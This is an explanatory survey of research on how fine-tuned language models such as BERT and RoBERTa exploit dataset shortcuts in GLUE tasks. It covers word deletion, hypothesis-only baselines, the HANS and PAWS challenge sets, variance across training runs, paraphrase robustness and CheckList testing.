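Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, deleted whole classes of words from every GLUE task except WNLI. They used software to tag each word's part of speech, then removed every word of one class, such as nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, pronouns, determiners, conjunctions or numerals. They corrupted the training data, the test data or both, and fine-tuned the smaller RoBERTa in each case.

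The table gives their results for nouns. The guessing score is the majority baseline for tasks scored by accuracy (roughly 50% where the labels are balanced) and zero for tasks scored by correlation. The last column gives the share of the model's lead over guessing that remained when nouns were removed only from the test items.

| Task | Guessing | Intact data | No nouns in training or test | No nouns in test only | Lead kept |
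|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50 | 94.6 | 88.8 | 87.3 | 84% |
| MNLI | 35 | 87.9 | 77.5 | 72.9 | 71% |
| MRPC | 68 | 88.7 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 69% |
| STS-B | 0 | 90.1 | 63.5 | 56.1 | 62% |
| QNLI | 50 | 92.6 | 82.0 | 71.0 | 49% |
| QQP | 63 | 91.3 | 84.2 | 72.6 | 33% |
| CoLA | 0 | 64.1 | 34.3 | 17.8 | 28% |
| RTE | 53 | 70.0 | 47.3 | 53.8 | 6% |

Talman and colleagues emphasise how high most of these scores remain, but how much skill a fall removes depends on the baseline. A 16-point fall on RTE removes almost all of the model's skill, while a 15-point fall on MNLI leaves most of it. The RTE score of 47.3 is exactly what a model would get by always giving the less common label, so training on sentences without nouns had probably failed. Removing verbs from the test items did less damage on most tasks, lowering scores by three to five points on six of the eight.

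CoLA is a special case because a grammatical sentence usually stops being grammatical when its nouns are removed. The original label is then wrong, so the fall in score doesn't measure a loss of ability.

For the other tasks, Talman and colleagues interpret a small fall in score as a sign that models use the remaining words as cues, without needing the meaning of the sentence. In 76% of the noun-less MRPC pairs that RoBERTa still judged correctly, the two sentences contained words that paraphrase each other. An emotion dictionary also found the right sentiment in 383 of the 761 noun-less film-review sentences that RoBERTa got right.

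But whether a cue of this kind counts as cheating depends on the task. With its nouns deleted, the review "An unclassifiably awful study in self - and audience-abuse" became "an unclassifiably awful in - and". A person would still call it negative, and for the right reason. Talman and colleagues acknowledge that fragments are not necessarily a problem for sentiment. For inference, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues say in *NLI Data Sanity Check* (2021) that sentences without nouns "arguably" make very little sense to people. Asking people to label the corrupted items would test this, but the 2022 experiments have no such comparison. RoBERTa may also restore some of the missing meaning, since it correctly guessed a deleted MRPC noun 14.7% of the time even when all the other nouns were missing.

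The 2021 experiments tested the smaller BERT on MNLI and showed that it did not ignore the small words. Removing adverbs from the test items lowered its accuracy from 83.7% to 72.4%, nearly as much as removing nouns (69.8%), which are 4.5 times as common. The drop may be this large because taggers usually class "not" and "never" as adverbs. These words are a cue to contradiction, but they also carry much of a sentence's meaning, so the result doesn't show whether BERT relied on the cue or understood the meaning.

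Shuffling a sentence changes only the order of its words. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) took items that BERT, RoBERTa and a third related model had classified correctly and randomly reordered the words of one sentence in each. On five GLUE tasks, 75% to 90% of the answers stayed correct, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy fell to about chance only on CoLA.

Pham and colleagues argue that a system which understands language should reject scrambled sentences or guess, but most readers could work out the meaning of "marijuana can cancer How you smoking give lung?" and match it to a similar question. The audit is better evidence about GLUE, where word order rarely decides the answer, than about what the models know. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) found in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* that various language tasks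 outside GLUE do need word order.

### Whether a trained model relies on the cue

A hypothesis-only classifier can only use cues in the hypothesis, but a model that receives both sentences might use the same cues or learn the intended task. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested which of these happens by picking SNLI items likely to contain artefacts and rewriting the premise by hand so that the label changed. In one item, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise about a green field. They changed the premise to put the girl in the Sahara, which made the label "entailment". A second person labelled the edited items without seeing the intended answers and largely agreed with them.

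A model that relied on the hypothesis would keep its old answer and be wrong. The smaller RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI, got about 73% of the 300 edited items right. It did worst, at 42%, on items whose label changed from neutral to entailment, though that figure is rough because there were only 50 items of each kind. So RoBERTa mostly used the premise but sometimes relied on the artefact instead.

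Elazar and colleagues automated the idea by replacing one sentence of each pair with a random one from the same dataset, which almost always leaves the pair unrelated. A model that had answered "entailment", "contradiction" or "paraphrase" should then change its answer. They checked 50 swapped items per dataset by hand, and for the three GLUE tasks below the answer should have changed in all 50.

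| Smaller BERT | Majority baseline | Accuracy from one sentence | Answers that changed after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 35.4% | 56.6% | 74.6% |
| RTE | 52.7% | 56.0% | 99.8% |
| QQP | 63.2% | 77.9% | 99.9% |

On MNLI, the smaller BERT kept a quarter of these answers when the premise was swapped for an unrelated one, and the larger BERT kept more than a third. The Quora pairs also contained a strong cue, but BERT hardly ever relied on it alone. Auditing the data could not have revealed this difference. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the swap misses a shortcut too, because random pairs share few words and a model that equates shared words with entailment would pass. The HANS challenge set tests for that shortcut.

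They also trained T5-large, a later Google model, on MNLI with added swapped pairs labelled neutral. The share of answers that changed after a swap rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 89.3%. Two models can therefore have the same benchmark score even though one often ignores the premise and the other almost never does. As the number of worked examples in GPT-3's prompt rose from none to nine, its MNLI accuracy rose from 53.7% to 77.4%, but the share of answers that changed after a swap fell from 93% to 62%.

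### Datasets designed to resist the audit

The hypothesis-only classifier is still in use. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) builds one from ELECTRA, another pretrained encoder, to show what a model can predict without the premise.

*Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a dataset, ANLI, that was meant to be harder to solve this way. Its writers had to find hypotheses that a model misclassified. The model was BERT in the first round and RoBERTa in the next two. When trained on ANLI alone, a hypothesis-only RoBERTa scored 51.0% on the first round and 42.6% on the second, while a RoBERTa that also had the premises scored 71.3% and 43.3%. In the second round, the cues in the hypothesis were weak, but adding the premise barely helped. *Adversarial NLI* attributes this to the difficulty of the test items, since the same training produced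 a model that scored 86% on MNLI. A low hypothesis-only score rules out only cues in the hypothesis, so a dataset can pass this audit and still contain other shortcuts, as Srikanth and Rudinger note, citing Feng and colleagues.

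## Challenge sets: models with equal scores that generalise differently

To catch a model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment, a tester needs sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but differ in meaning. Such pairs form a challenge set, a collection of examples built so that a particular shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a challenge set for natural language inference called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems).

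### The three shortcuts that HANS targets

HANS targets three heuristics that a model could learn from MNLI. A model using the lexical overlap heuristic answers "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. With the subsequence heuristic, it gives that answer whenever the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and with the constituent heuristic, whenever that stretch is also a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause.

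These rules often work. For example, "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer". For each rule, the table shows a case where it fails, the number of MNLI training examples that fit it and the number that contradict it. The lexical overlap counts include the examples in the other two rows, since a hypothesis copied from the premise contains only words from the premise.

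| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow | Fit | Contradict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

A model may learn little even from the 261 exceptions. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can treat a dropped "not" as a sign of contradiction to get these right, and still apply the overlap rule to everything else.

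For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates in which the heuristic gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all. One template has the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" and the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]", which produces pairs like "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". They chose the vocabulary to make every sentence plausible. Otherwise a model could reject "The book read the student" simply because books don't read.

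HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and counts an answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" as non-entailment. A model that follows one of the heuristics answers "entailment" to every pair written to test that heuristic, so it scores 100% on the half where the premise entails the hypothesis and 0% on the other half. Its average is 50%, the same as for random guessing, but a guesser would score about 50% on each half, so the two halves have to be read separately.

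McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, including the smaller BERT. All four were nearly always right on the first half and mostly scored below 10% on the second. ESIM, which can use word order, did no better than the model that ignores it by design. BERT did somewhat better on the lexical overlap items. It got 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor" right, but 0% of pairs in which the subject and object swapped places.

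The sentences are also hard for people. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, compared with the 92% that Nangia and Bowman found on MNLI. But they scored 75% when the hypothesis followed from the premise and 77% when it didn't, so these heuristics don't seem to explain their mistakes. Three linguists averaged 97%.

### One hundred runs of BERT

Fine-tuning involves chance because the new classifier layer starts with random weights and the training examples come in random order. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the initial classifier weights and the order of the examples. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and made three passes through the same data.

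They then tested each run on HANS and on MNLI's matched development set, which has 9,815 items that were not used in training. Accuracy on the development set ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%.

The runs were also consistent on the half of HANS where the heuristics work, with average accuracy of 96% to 99% for the three heuristics. They differed most on the pairs where the lexical overlap heuristic fails. The table gives accuracy on the five constructions in that group.

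| Construction | Pair that a model should reject | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The senators mentioned the artist. / The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. / The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. / The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
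| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. / The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. / The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All five | | 5% | 28% | 55% |

BERT's 0% on swaps in the original HANS test was therefore at the bottom of a wide range across runs. A researcher who happened to train one of the best runs would have reported that BERT usually distinguishes subjects from objects. The failure on passives is a more reliable finding, because every run shared it.

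### Why the MNLI score hides the difference

On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the MNLI items. If their errors were independent, two models with 84% accuracy would agree on at most about 73%. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 items and all 100 were wrong on 526, so 72% of the development set could not show any difference in accuracy between runs.

The remaining items could distinguish the runs, but few of them involve the constructions in HANS. Only 261 of MNLI's training examples, or 0.07%, contradict the lexical overlap heuristic. At that rate, the development set would contain six or seven such examples. A run that got all of them right would score only 0.07 points higher than an otherwise equal run that got them all wrong. The best and worst of the 100 runs were 1.2 points apart, so a 0.07-point difference would go unnoticed.

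### Two groups of runs

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that the 100 runs fall into two groups, which can be identified without using HANS at all. They compared the runs' weights. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights of two runs, mixing them in different proportions gives a line of new models from one to the other:

$$\theta_\alpha=\alpha\,\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_B,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

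Each mixture has a loss $L$, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct labels. The barrier between two runs is the most by which the loss of a mixture exceeds the corresponding mixture of the two losses:

$$\text{barrier}=\max_{\alpha}\Big[L(\theta_\alpha)-\big(\alpha L(\theta_A)+(1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\big)\Big].$$

If there is no barrier between two runs, they lie in the same valley of the loss surface. If the barrier is high, a ridge separates them, and a model halfway between them is worse than either. Juneja and colleagues used MNLI items to measure the largest barrier on any stretch of each line between two runs, and grouped the runs by these measurements.

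One valley held 88 runs and the other held 12. On the HANS pairs where lexical overlap misleads, the larger group averaged 30.1% and the smaller 9.6%, and none of the 12 scored above about 16%.

Runs that did well where the constituent heuristic fails tended to be in the smaller group, so the larger group isn't simply better at the task. Juneja and colleagues infer that the larger group uses grammatical structure, and so can also be misled by a shortcut that depends on it, while the smaller group treats a sentence more like an unordered set of words. They call the runs that did best on lexical overlap "generalising", but the term is relative, since an average of 30% is still well below chance.

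MNLI accuracy differed slightly between the groups, averaging 84.4% in the larger and 83.9% in the smaller. The difference amounts to about 49 items, but only six or seven items directly contradict the overlap heuristic, so the groups probably differ in other ways too. Still, their scores overlap, and a run with 84.1% could belong to either group. Juneja and colleagues also caution that they measured accuracy and barriers on the same MNLI items, which weakens the evidence for a link between the two.

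More training would probably not have moved the runs out of the smaller group. In a parallel set of 100 runs on Quora question pairs, models near the edge of the weaker group sometimes drifted towards the other group as fine-tuning continued, but models near the centre of the weaker group moved further into it.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, located the difference inside the network. They took the ten MNLI runs that did best on the lexical overlap pairs and the ten that did worst, joined the early layers of one run to the later layers of another without further training, and measured the hybrid's accuracy on MNLI. Hybrids of two good runs or two bad runs worked almost as well as the originals wherever the join was. Hybrids of a good and a bad run also worked if the join came early, but lost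 accuracy when it came after about three quarters of the layers. The runs therefore had similar representations through most of the network and differed mainly in how the last layers used them.

### Separating real differences from luck

Two equally good models can get different scores on a finite test set because one happens to be right on a few more of its items. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, worked out how to subtract this effect. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get item $i$ wrong. If a run's errors on different items are independent, like tosses of separately weighted coins, its error rate on $n$ items has variance $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$. Any variance beyond that reflects real differences in quality:

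$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(\text{observed variance}-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right).$$

Jordan fine-tuned each size of BERT 1,000 times on MRPC, GLUE's news-paraphrase task. The smaller BERT's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of the real differences between runs was only 0.21. For the larger BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. So when Devlin and colleagues ran several restarts of the larger model and kept the best, they were probably selecting a better model. Doing the same with the smaller one gains little, since the top 15% of its runs on the validation items scored only 0.09 points above average on the test items.

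The same reasoning applies to the 100 MNLI runs. Pairs of runs disagreed on 6.9% of items, so independent errors would produce a standard deviation of up to 0.19 points. The actual figure was about 0.2 within each of Juneja and colleagues' groups, so the MNLI scores varied little more than they would by chance. On the 1,000 subject-object swaps in HANS, independent errors would produce a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points, but the actual figure was 17, so the runs had learned different things.

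Image recognition shows a milder version of this pattern. Across 1,000 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, Jordan estimated real differences of 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. It is unknown why the differences grow when the test data are less like the training data. These differences mean that a robustness result from one fine-tuned model may not hold for another, even if their benchmark scores match.

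### Adding a few hundred examples

BERT might fail on HANS because it never learned enough grammar in pretraining, or because it learned the grammar but training on MNLI did little to make BERT use it. There was already some evidence for the second explanation. According to McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, Goldberg had found that BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects.

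In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tested the two explanations by adding a small number of examples to MNLI's training set. They took sentences such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", swapped the subject and object to get "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labelled each pair as non-entailment. If BERT already represented the grammar, a few examples of this one construction should also improve its performance on others.

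The added data had flaws. The software turned "The carriage made a lot of noise" into "A lot of noise made the carriage". Some of the labels were also doubtful, because if the buyer met the seller, the seller probably met the buyer. The table gives the average accuracy for each amount of added data.

| Test items | None added | 101 added | 405 added | 1,215 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
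| *Overlap misleads:* subject-object swap | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrase | 41% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| Relative clause | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| Conjunction | 45% | 59% | 69% | 81% |
| Passive | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| *Overlap gives the right answer* | 96% | 93% | 77% | 77% |

With 405 added examples, about 0.1% of the training set, BERT got every swap right. It also improved greatly on relative clauses and prepositional phrases, which none of the added examples was designed to teach. This supports the idea that BERT had already learned the grammar but wasn't using it. Passives were an exception, and Min and colleagues suspect that pretraining hadn't taught BERT enough about them. Adding sentences with randomly shuffled words and random labels brought no reliable improvement, so BERT needed examples that showed how word order affects meaning.

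Min and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on the pairs where overlap misleads, but the last row shows that it also fell from 96% to 77% where overlap gives the right answer. Average accuracy over both halves rose from 62% to 75%. Part of the gain on misleading pairs must come from the model answering "non-entailment" more often. Accuracy improved less on the other two heuristics, reaching 23% on misleading pairs for subsequences and 18% for constituents.

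McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had tried the same approach on a larger scale, adding 30,000 examples from the HANS templates themselves. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy went from 84.1% to 84.4%. But when they withheld some of the templates from training, BERT scored 0% on passive sentences that did entail the hypothesis. All the passive sentences left in the training data were non-entailments, and BERT had apparently learned to predict non-entailment whenever the premise was passive. Extra data can replace one shortcut with another, and the MNLI score would not show that either.

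### The same test for paraphrases

The same shortcut can help a model on Quora question pairs, GLUE's largest paraphrase task, because questions with nearly identical words usually mean the same thing. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) point out that existing paraphrase datasets lacked pairs like "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Their dataset, PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling), has 108,463 pairs that share most of their words.

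To build PAWS, software swapped words within sentences, which often changed the meaning, and used a language model to keep the results natural. It also translated sentences into another language and back, which tends to produce paraphrases with a different word order. Human raters then judged whether the sentences were fluent and whether each pair meant the same. A model can't do well by calling every high-overlap pair a paraphrase, or by rejecting them all. One part of PAWS starts from Quora questions and another from Wikipedia sentences. *ParaFusion* (2024), which introduces a later paraphrase dataset, describes a considerable portion of PAWS as noisy but the labelled portion as high quality.

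Leading models trained on existing datasets scored below 40% on PAWS. With only two possible answers, that is worse than guessing, and it suggests that the models were labelling most non-paraphrases as paraphrases. Juneja and colleagues' 100 BERT models trained on Quora pairs also did much worse on the Quora part of PAWS. Their two groups averaged F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.87 on ordinary Quora pairs, but 0.44 and 0.42 on the scrambled ones. Because the groups hardly differed on the scrambled pairs, the evidence that they follow different strategies is much weaker than for MNLI.

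When Zhang and colleagues added PAWS examples to the training data, the stronger models' accuracy on PAWS rose to 85% and their performance on the existing tasks held steady. Models that could not relate distant words in a sentence still failed. As with HANS, the original training data lacked examples of a distinction that the stronger models could learn.

### Whether unusual sentences matter

One objection to HANS is that nobody writes sentences like "The lawyer by the actor ran", and that a model which fails on them may still be good enough for real text. MNLI's training data partly supports this objection. The overlap heuristic gives the right answer for 89% of the training examples in which the premise contains all the hypothesis's words, but for only half of the examples in HANS, because its designers chose that proportion. A HANS score therefore can't be converted into an error rate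 on real text.

But the proportion of counterexamples in MNLI isn't a good estimate for real text either. Crowdworkers wrote its hypotheses on request, and reusing the premise's words is an easy way to write one that follows. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen suggest that any inference dataset made this way would have few counterexamples. How often the shortcut fails in practice depends on the application. A model that confuses flights to Florida with flights from Florida is useless for a travel website.

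Some evidence also suggests that the failure extends beyond templates. In the premise of one of the 526 MNLI items that all 100 runs got wrong, Ca'daan "left Whitebelly in Fena Dim and borrowed Gray Cloud from his uncle". The hypothesis, that he borrowed Whitebelly, reuses the premise's words in the wrong roles. PAWS found the same weakness in sentences based on real questions and encyclopaedia text. The BERT model trained on extra HANS-style examples also improved on a separate set of comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog, that used different words and a construction absent from HANS. It improved a lot on short sentences and modestly on long ones.

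The weakness is less severe in RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with longer pretraining. Juneja and colleagues found that RoBERTa did significantly better than BERT on the HANS pairs where overlap misleads, and that its runs did not split into clear groups. They suggest that BERT might also have benefited from more pretraining. But RoBERTa dates from 2019, so its improvement is only early evidence of how far later training has removed the problem, and neither model's HANS score should be used to estimate a current large language model's.

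## Controlled rewording of test items by people and by rule

The sentences in HANS and PAWS were designed to expose one particular shortcut. To test whether ordinary rewording lowers a GLUE score, a researcher can instead reword existing test items without looking at any model's answers, then compare a model's answers on the two versions.

In *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023) reworded RTE items. They began with 2,400 premise-hypothesis pairs from the first three RTE competitions, which also supplied much of GLUE's RTE data. A paraphrasing model wrote three new versions of every premise and hypothesis, or 14,400 sentences. Software discarded those that shared too many words with the original, which left 2,449. Crowdworkers checked their grammar and scored them from 0 to 100 for closeness in meaning to the original, and 1,350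 passed.

In one premise that passed, the cost of security at a G8 summit "is expected to top $150 million". The new version changes "gather" to "meet" for the world leaders, moves the date, and replaces "is expected to top" with "will top". The hypothesis is that security will probably cost more than $150 million.

Pairing the new sentences with their originals gave 1,178 items. Verma and colleagues read these themselves and removed 52 in which the rewording had changed the correct answer. Of the remaining 1,126 items, 402 have a new premise, 602 have a new hypothesis and 122 have both.

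They trained four models on MNLI, including the larger BERT and the larger RoBERTa, and merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label to match RTE. GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model from 2020, was not trained this way but was asked "Does the premise entail the hypothesis?" With only two labels, the flip rate is the share of changed answers. The "Lost" and "Gained" columns can be calculated from the other three.

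| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reworded | Lost | Gained | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 54.0% | 54.7% | 82 | 90 | 15.3% |
| Recurrent network | 51.6% | 51.2% | 96 | 92 | 16.7% |
| BERT | 72.1% | 72.6% | 51 | 56 | 9.5% |
| RoBERTa | 83.8% | 82.6% | 52 | 38 | 8.0% |
| GPT-3 | 80.9% | 79.1% | 67 | 47 | 10.1% |

Judged by accuracy alone, rewording did BERT no harm at all. Yet 107 of its answers changed.

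GPT-3 was almost nine points more accurate than BERT but changed its answer on seven more items. A difference that small could easily be chance, so it doesn't establish that GPT-3 was less stable. But the higher accuracy brought no visible gain in stability, which is a counterexample to inferring robustness from accuracy. When the edits changed both sentences, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3 changed 12% to 14% of their answers, though these figures are rough because there were only 122 such items.

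Verma and colleagues also report that models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones. RoBERTa changed 20.9% of its wrong answers and 5.5% of its right ones. Most of that difference is expected because RoBERTa started with 944 right answers and only 182 wrong ones. If equal numbers had changed in each direction, leaving accuracy level, a wrong answer would have been about five times as likely to change as a right one, and the actual ratio was just under four.

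Studies of newer systems have also found that rewording changes individual answers while accuracy stays steady. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), rewording had no detectable effect on the accuracy of four models that answer questions about pathology slides, but 8% to 23% of their answers changed. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) calls this an "illusion of stability" in the evaluation of language models.

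### How much of a model's error comes from wording

A flip rate depends partly on accuracy, so RoBERTa's 8.0% and BERT's 9.5% aren't directly comparable. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, offer a correction. Suppose that each problem has many rewordings, and let $\theta$ be the share of them that a model gets right. If someone picks two rewordings at random, the chance that the model gets exactly one of them right is $2\theta(1-\theta)$. Averaging over all problems gives the expected flip rate $F$. With overall accuracy $A$, the share of the variation in correctness that comes from wording is

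$$\text{wording share}=\frac{F}{2A(1-A)},\qquad F=2\,\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)].$$

The denominator is the flip rate expected if success on one wording were independent of success on another. The share is 0 when the model gets each problem either always right or always wrong, and 1 when every problem has the same chance of success and all the variation comes from which wording the model sees.

The formula gives 24% for BERT, 29% for RoBERTa and 32% for GPT-3 on the paraphrased RTE items. RoBERTa's lower flip rate is therefore expected from its higher accuracy, and there is no sign that it handles rewording better than BERT.

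Srikanth and colleagues built a test from 1,000 reasoning problems in four datasets. In one problem, a woman throws a bowling ball and the hypothesis is that she is getting a strike. The model has to decide whether a further sentence, "The bowling ball falls in the gutter first", makes a strike more or less likely. Crowdworkers who could see the whole problem reworded these further sentences, and 7,782 rewordings passed a manual check.

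RoBERTa's accuracy on these rewordings was 78% to 88%, after a correction for how Srikanth and colleagues sampled the problems. The model got two wordings of the same problem both right or both wrong 86% to 92% of the time. By the formula above, wording accounts for about 38% of the variation on three of the datasets and 45% on the fourth.

These shares are higher than on RTE, possibly because people reword more freely than software does. To test this, Srikanth and colleagues collected 7,295 machine-written rewordings of the same problems. On three of the four datasets, RoBERTa was more consistent on the machine's versions than on the human ones, which differed more from the originals in vocabulary and grammar. A test with machine paraphrases, like the one on RTE, may therefore understate how much a model's answers vary with the way people write. Large tests use machine paraphrases anyway,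 because writing every version by hand would take too long. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), for example, rewords whole benchmarks for large language models, a total of 53,966 questions.

### Changing only a company's name

A narrower edit replaces only a name. *What's in a Name?* (2020) reports such a test on the 218 pairs in MRPC, GLUE's news-paraphrase task, that mention an organisation in both sentences. Software replaced the name in both sentences with that of a random Fortune 500 company, 50 times for each pair. This change shouldn't affect whether the sentences are paraphrases. But the smaller BERT correctly judged that two sentences about a dispute over retirement benefits were not paraphrases when the name was "Goldman", and judged that they were when it was "Novell".

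BERT's F1 score was 84.8 on the original pairs, 79.9 with the worst name for each pair, and 90.0 with the best. This range of about ten points overstates the effect of a typical change of name, because the study picked the worst and best names separately for each pair after seeing how BERT did on all 50. For 86.8% of the pairs, none of the names changed the answer. A single random substitution would therefore change at most 13.2% of answers, and probably far fewer, since a pair counted as unstable if even one of the 50 names changed the answer.

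Unfamiliar names don't explain the errors, since BERT did better with "Facebook", which never appears in the task's training data, than with "Microsoft", which appears in more than 30 training pairs. The kind of task mattered much more. On SQuAD, a reading test, replacing people's names lowered BERT's F1 only from 82.0 to 81.9. On a task where the model has to link each pronoun to the right person, all answers stayed the same in only 13% of documents, although each document contains many answers and a single change was enough to exclude it.

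### Eight edits across GLUE

In *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models*, Neerudu, Oota and colleagues (2023) applied eight simple edits to the GLUE tasks and tested fine-tuned copies of the smaller BERT, GPT-2 (an OpenAI model that reads only from left to right) and T5. Their robustness score is the model's score on the edited items divided by its score on the originals, so 1 means no net loss. The table gives BERT's results on six tasks.

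| Edit | CoLA | SST-2 | MRPC | STS-B | QQP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop nouns | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Drop verbs | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Drop first word | 0.48 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Drop last word | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Swap words | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Add irrelevant words | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
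| Change characters | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Switch gender | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Outside CoLA, changing characters and dropping nouns lowered scores the most, and the sentiment task (SST-2) was the least affected. The character edit is severe because it replaces each character with a probability of 10%, which misspells about four in ten five-letter words.

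Most of these edits damage a sentence rather than reword it. On CoLA, as in Talman and colleagues' tests, the original label is often wrong after the edit. A high score can be just as hard to interpret, because if swapping words reverses the meaning of a premise, a model that keeps its answer scores well even though that answer is now wrong. Switching the gender of a word is the edit most likely to leave the correct answer unchanged, and BERT kept at least 95% of its score under that edit on all six tasks. Even then, the ratio could hide offsetting changes, as an accuracy gap can.

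Neerudu and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 was the most robust of the three models. However, the ratio favours weak models, because their scores have less room to fall. On MRPC, changing characters cut BERT's accuracy from 83% to about 36%, while GPT-2's fell only from 72% to about 70%. But roughly two thirds of MRPC pairs are paraphrases, so a model that labelled every pair a paraphrase would score nearly as well as GPT-2 did. A model that rejected every pair would score close to BERT's 36%, and rejecting garbled pairs is arguably sensible.

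### CheckList

Each of the eight edits follows the same rule in every task, whether or not it changes the correct answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method adapted from software testing that requires the tester to state the expected result of each edit in advance. The tester draws up a grid with language skills (such as negation, names and the order of events) as rows and three types of test as columns.

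A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences with known answers, usually generated from a template. An invariance test edits an input in a way that should not change the model's answer. A directional test edits an input in a way that should move the answer in a known direction or to a known label. Invariance and directional tests work on unlabelled text because they compare the model's answers before and after the edit, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer to the original.

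Ribeiro and colleagues tested the smaller BERT and RoBERTa after fine-tuning them on SST-2 and on Quora question pairs (QQP). The table has one example of each type.

| Type | Example | Expected result | BERT fails | RoBERTa fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality (SST-2) | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Positive or neutral | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| Invariance (SST-2) | In a tweet about missing a plane "in San Jose", change the city to Denver | Same answer | 7.6% | 6.4% |
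| Directional (QQP) | In one of two questions about what India thinks of Donald Trump, change the name to John Green | Not duplicates | 35.1% | 30.1% |

Another directional test on QQP, the one closest to plain rewording, pairs a question with its own paraphrase, such as "Can I gain weight from not eating enough?" and the same question beginning "Do you think I can". The model should label them duplicates. BERT failed on 69% of these pairs and RoBERTa on 25%, although both scored about 91% on ordinary QQP items.

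The two models also failed on different tests. One test paired a question about someone's life before becoming an agent with a question about her life after becoming an agent. BERT wrongly labelled all such pairs as duplicates, while RoBERTa made no errors. Ribeiro and colleagues tested one trained copy of each model. Another copy might have failed on different tests, since McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT runs varied so widely on HANS.

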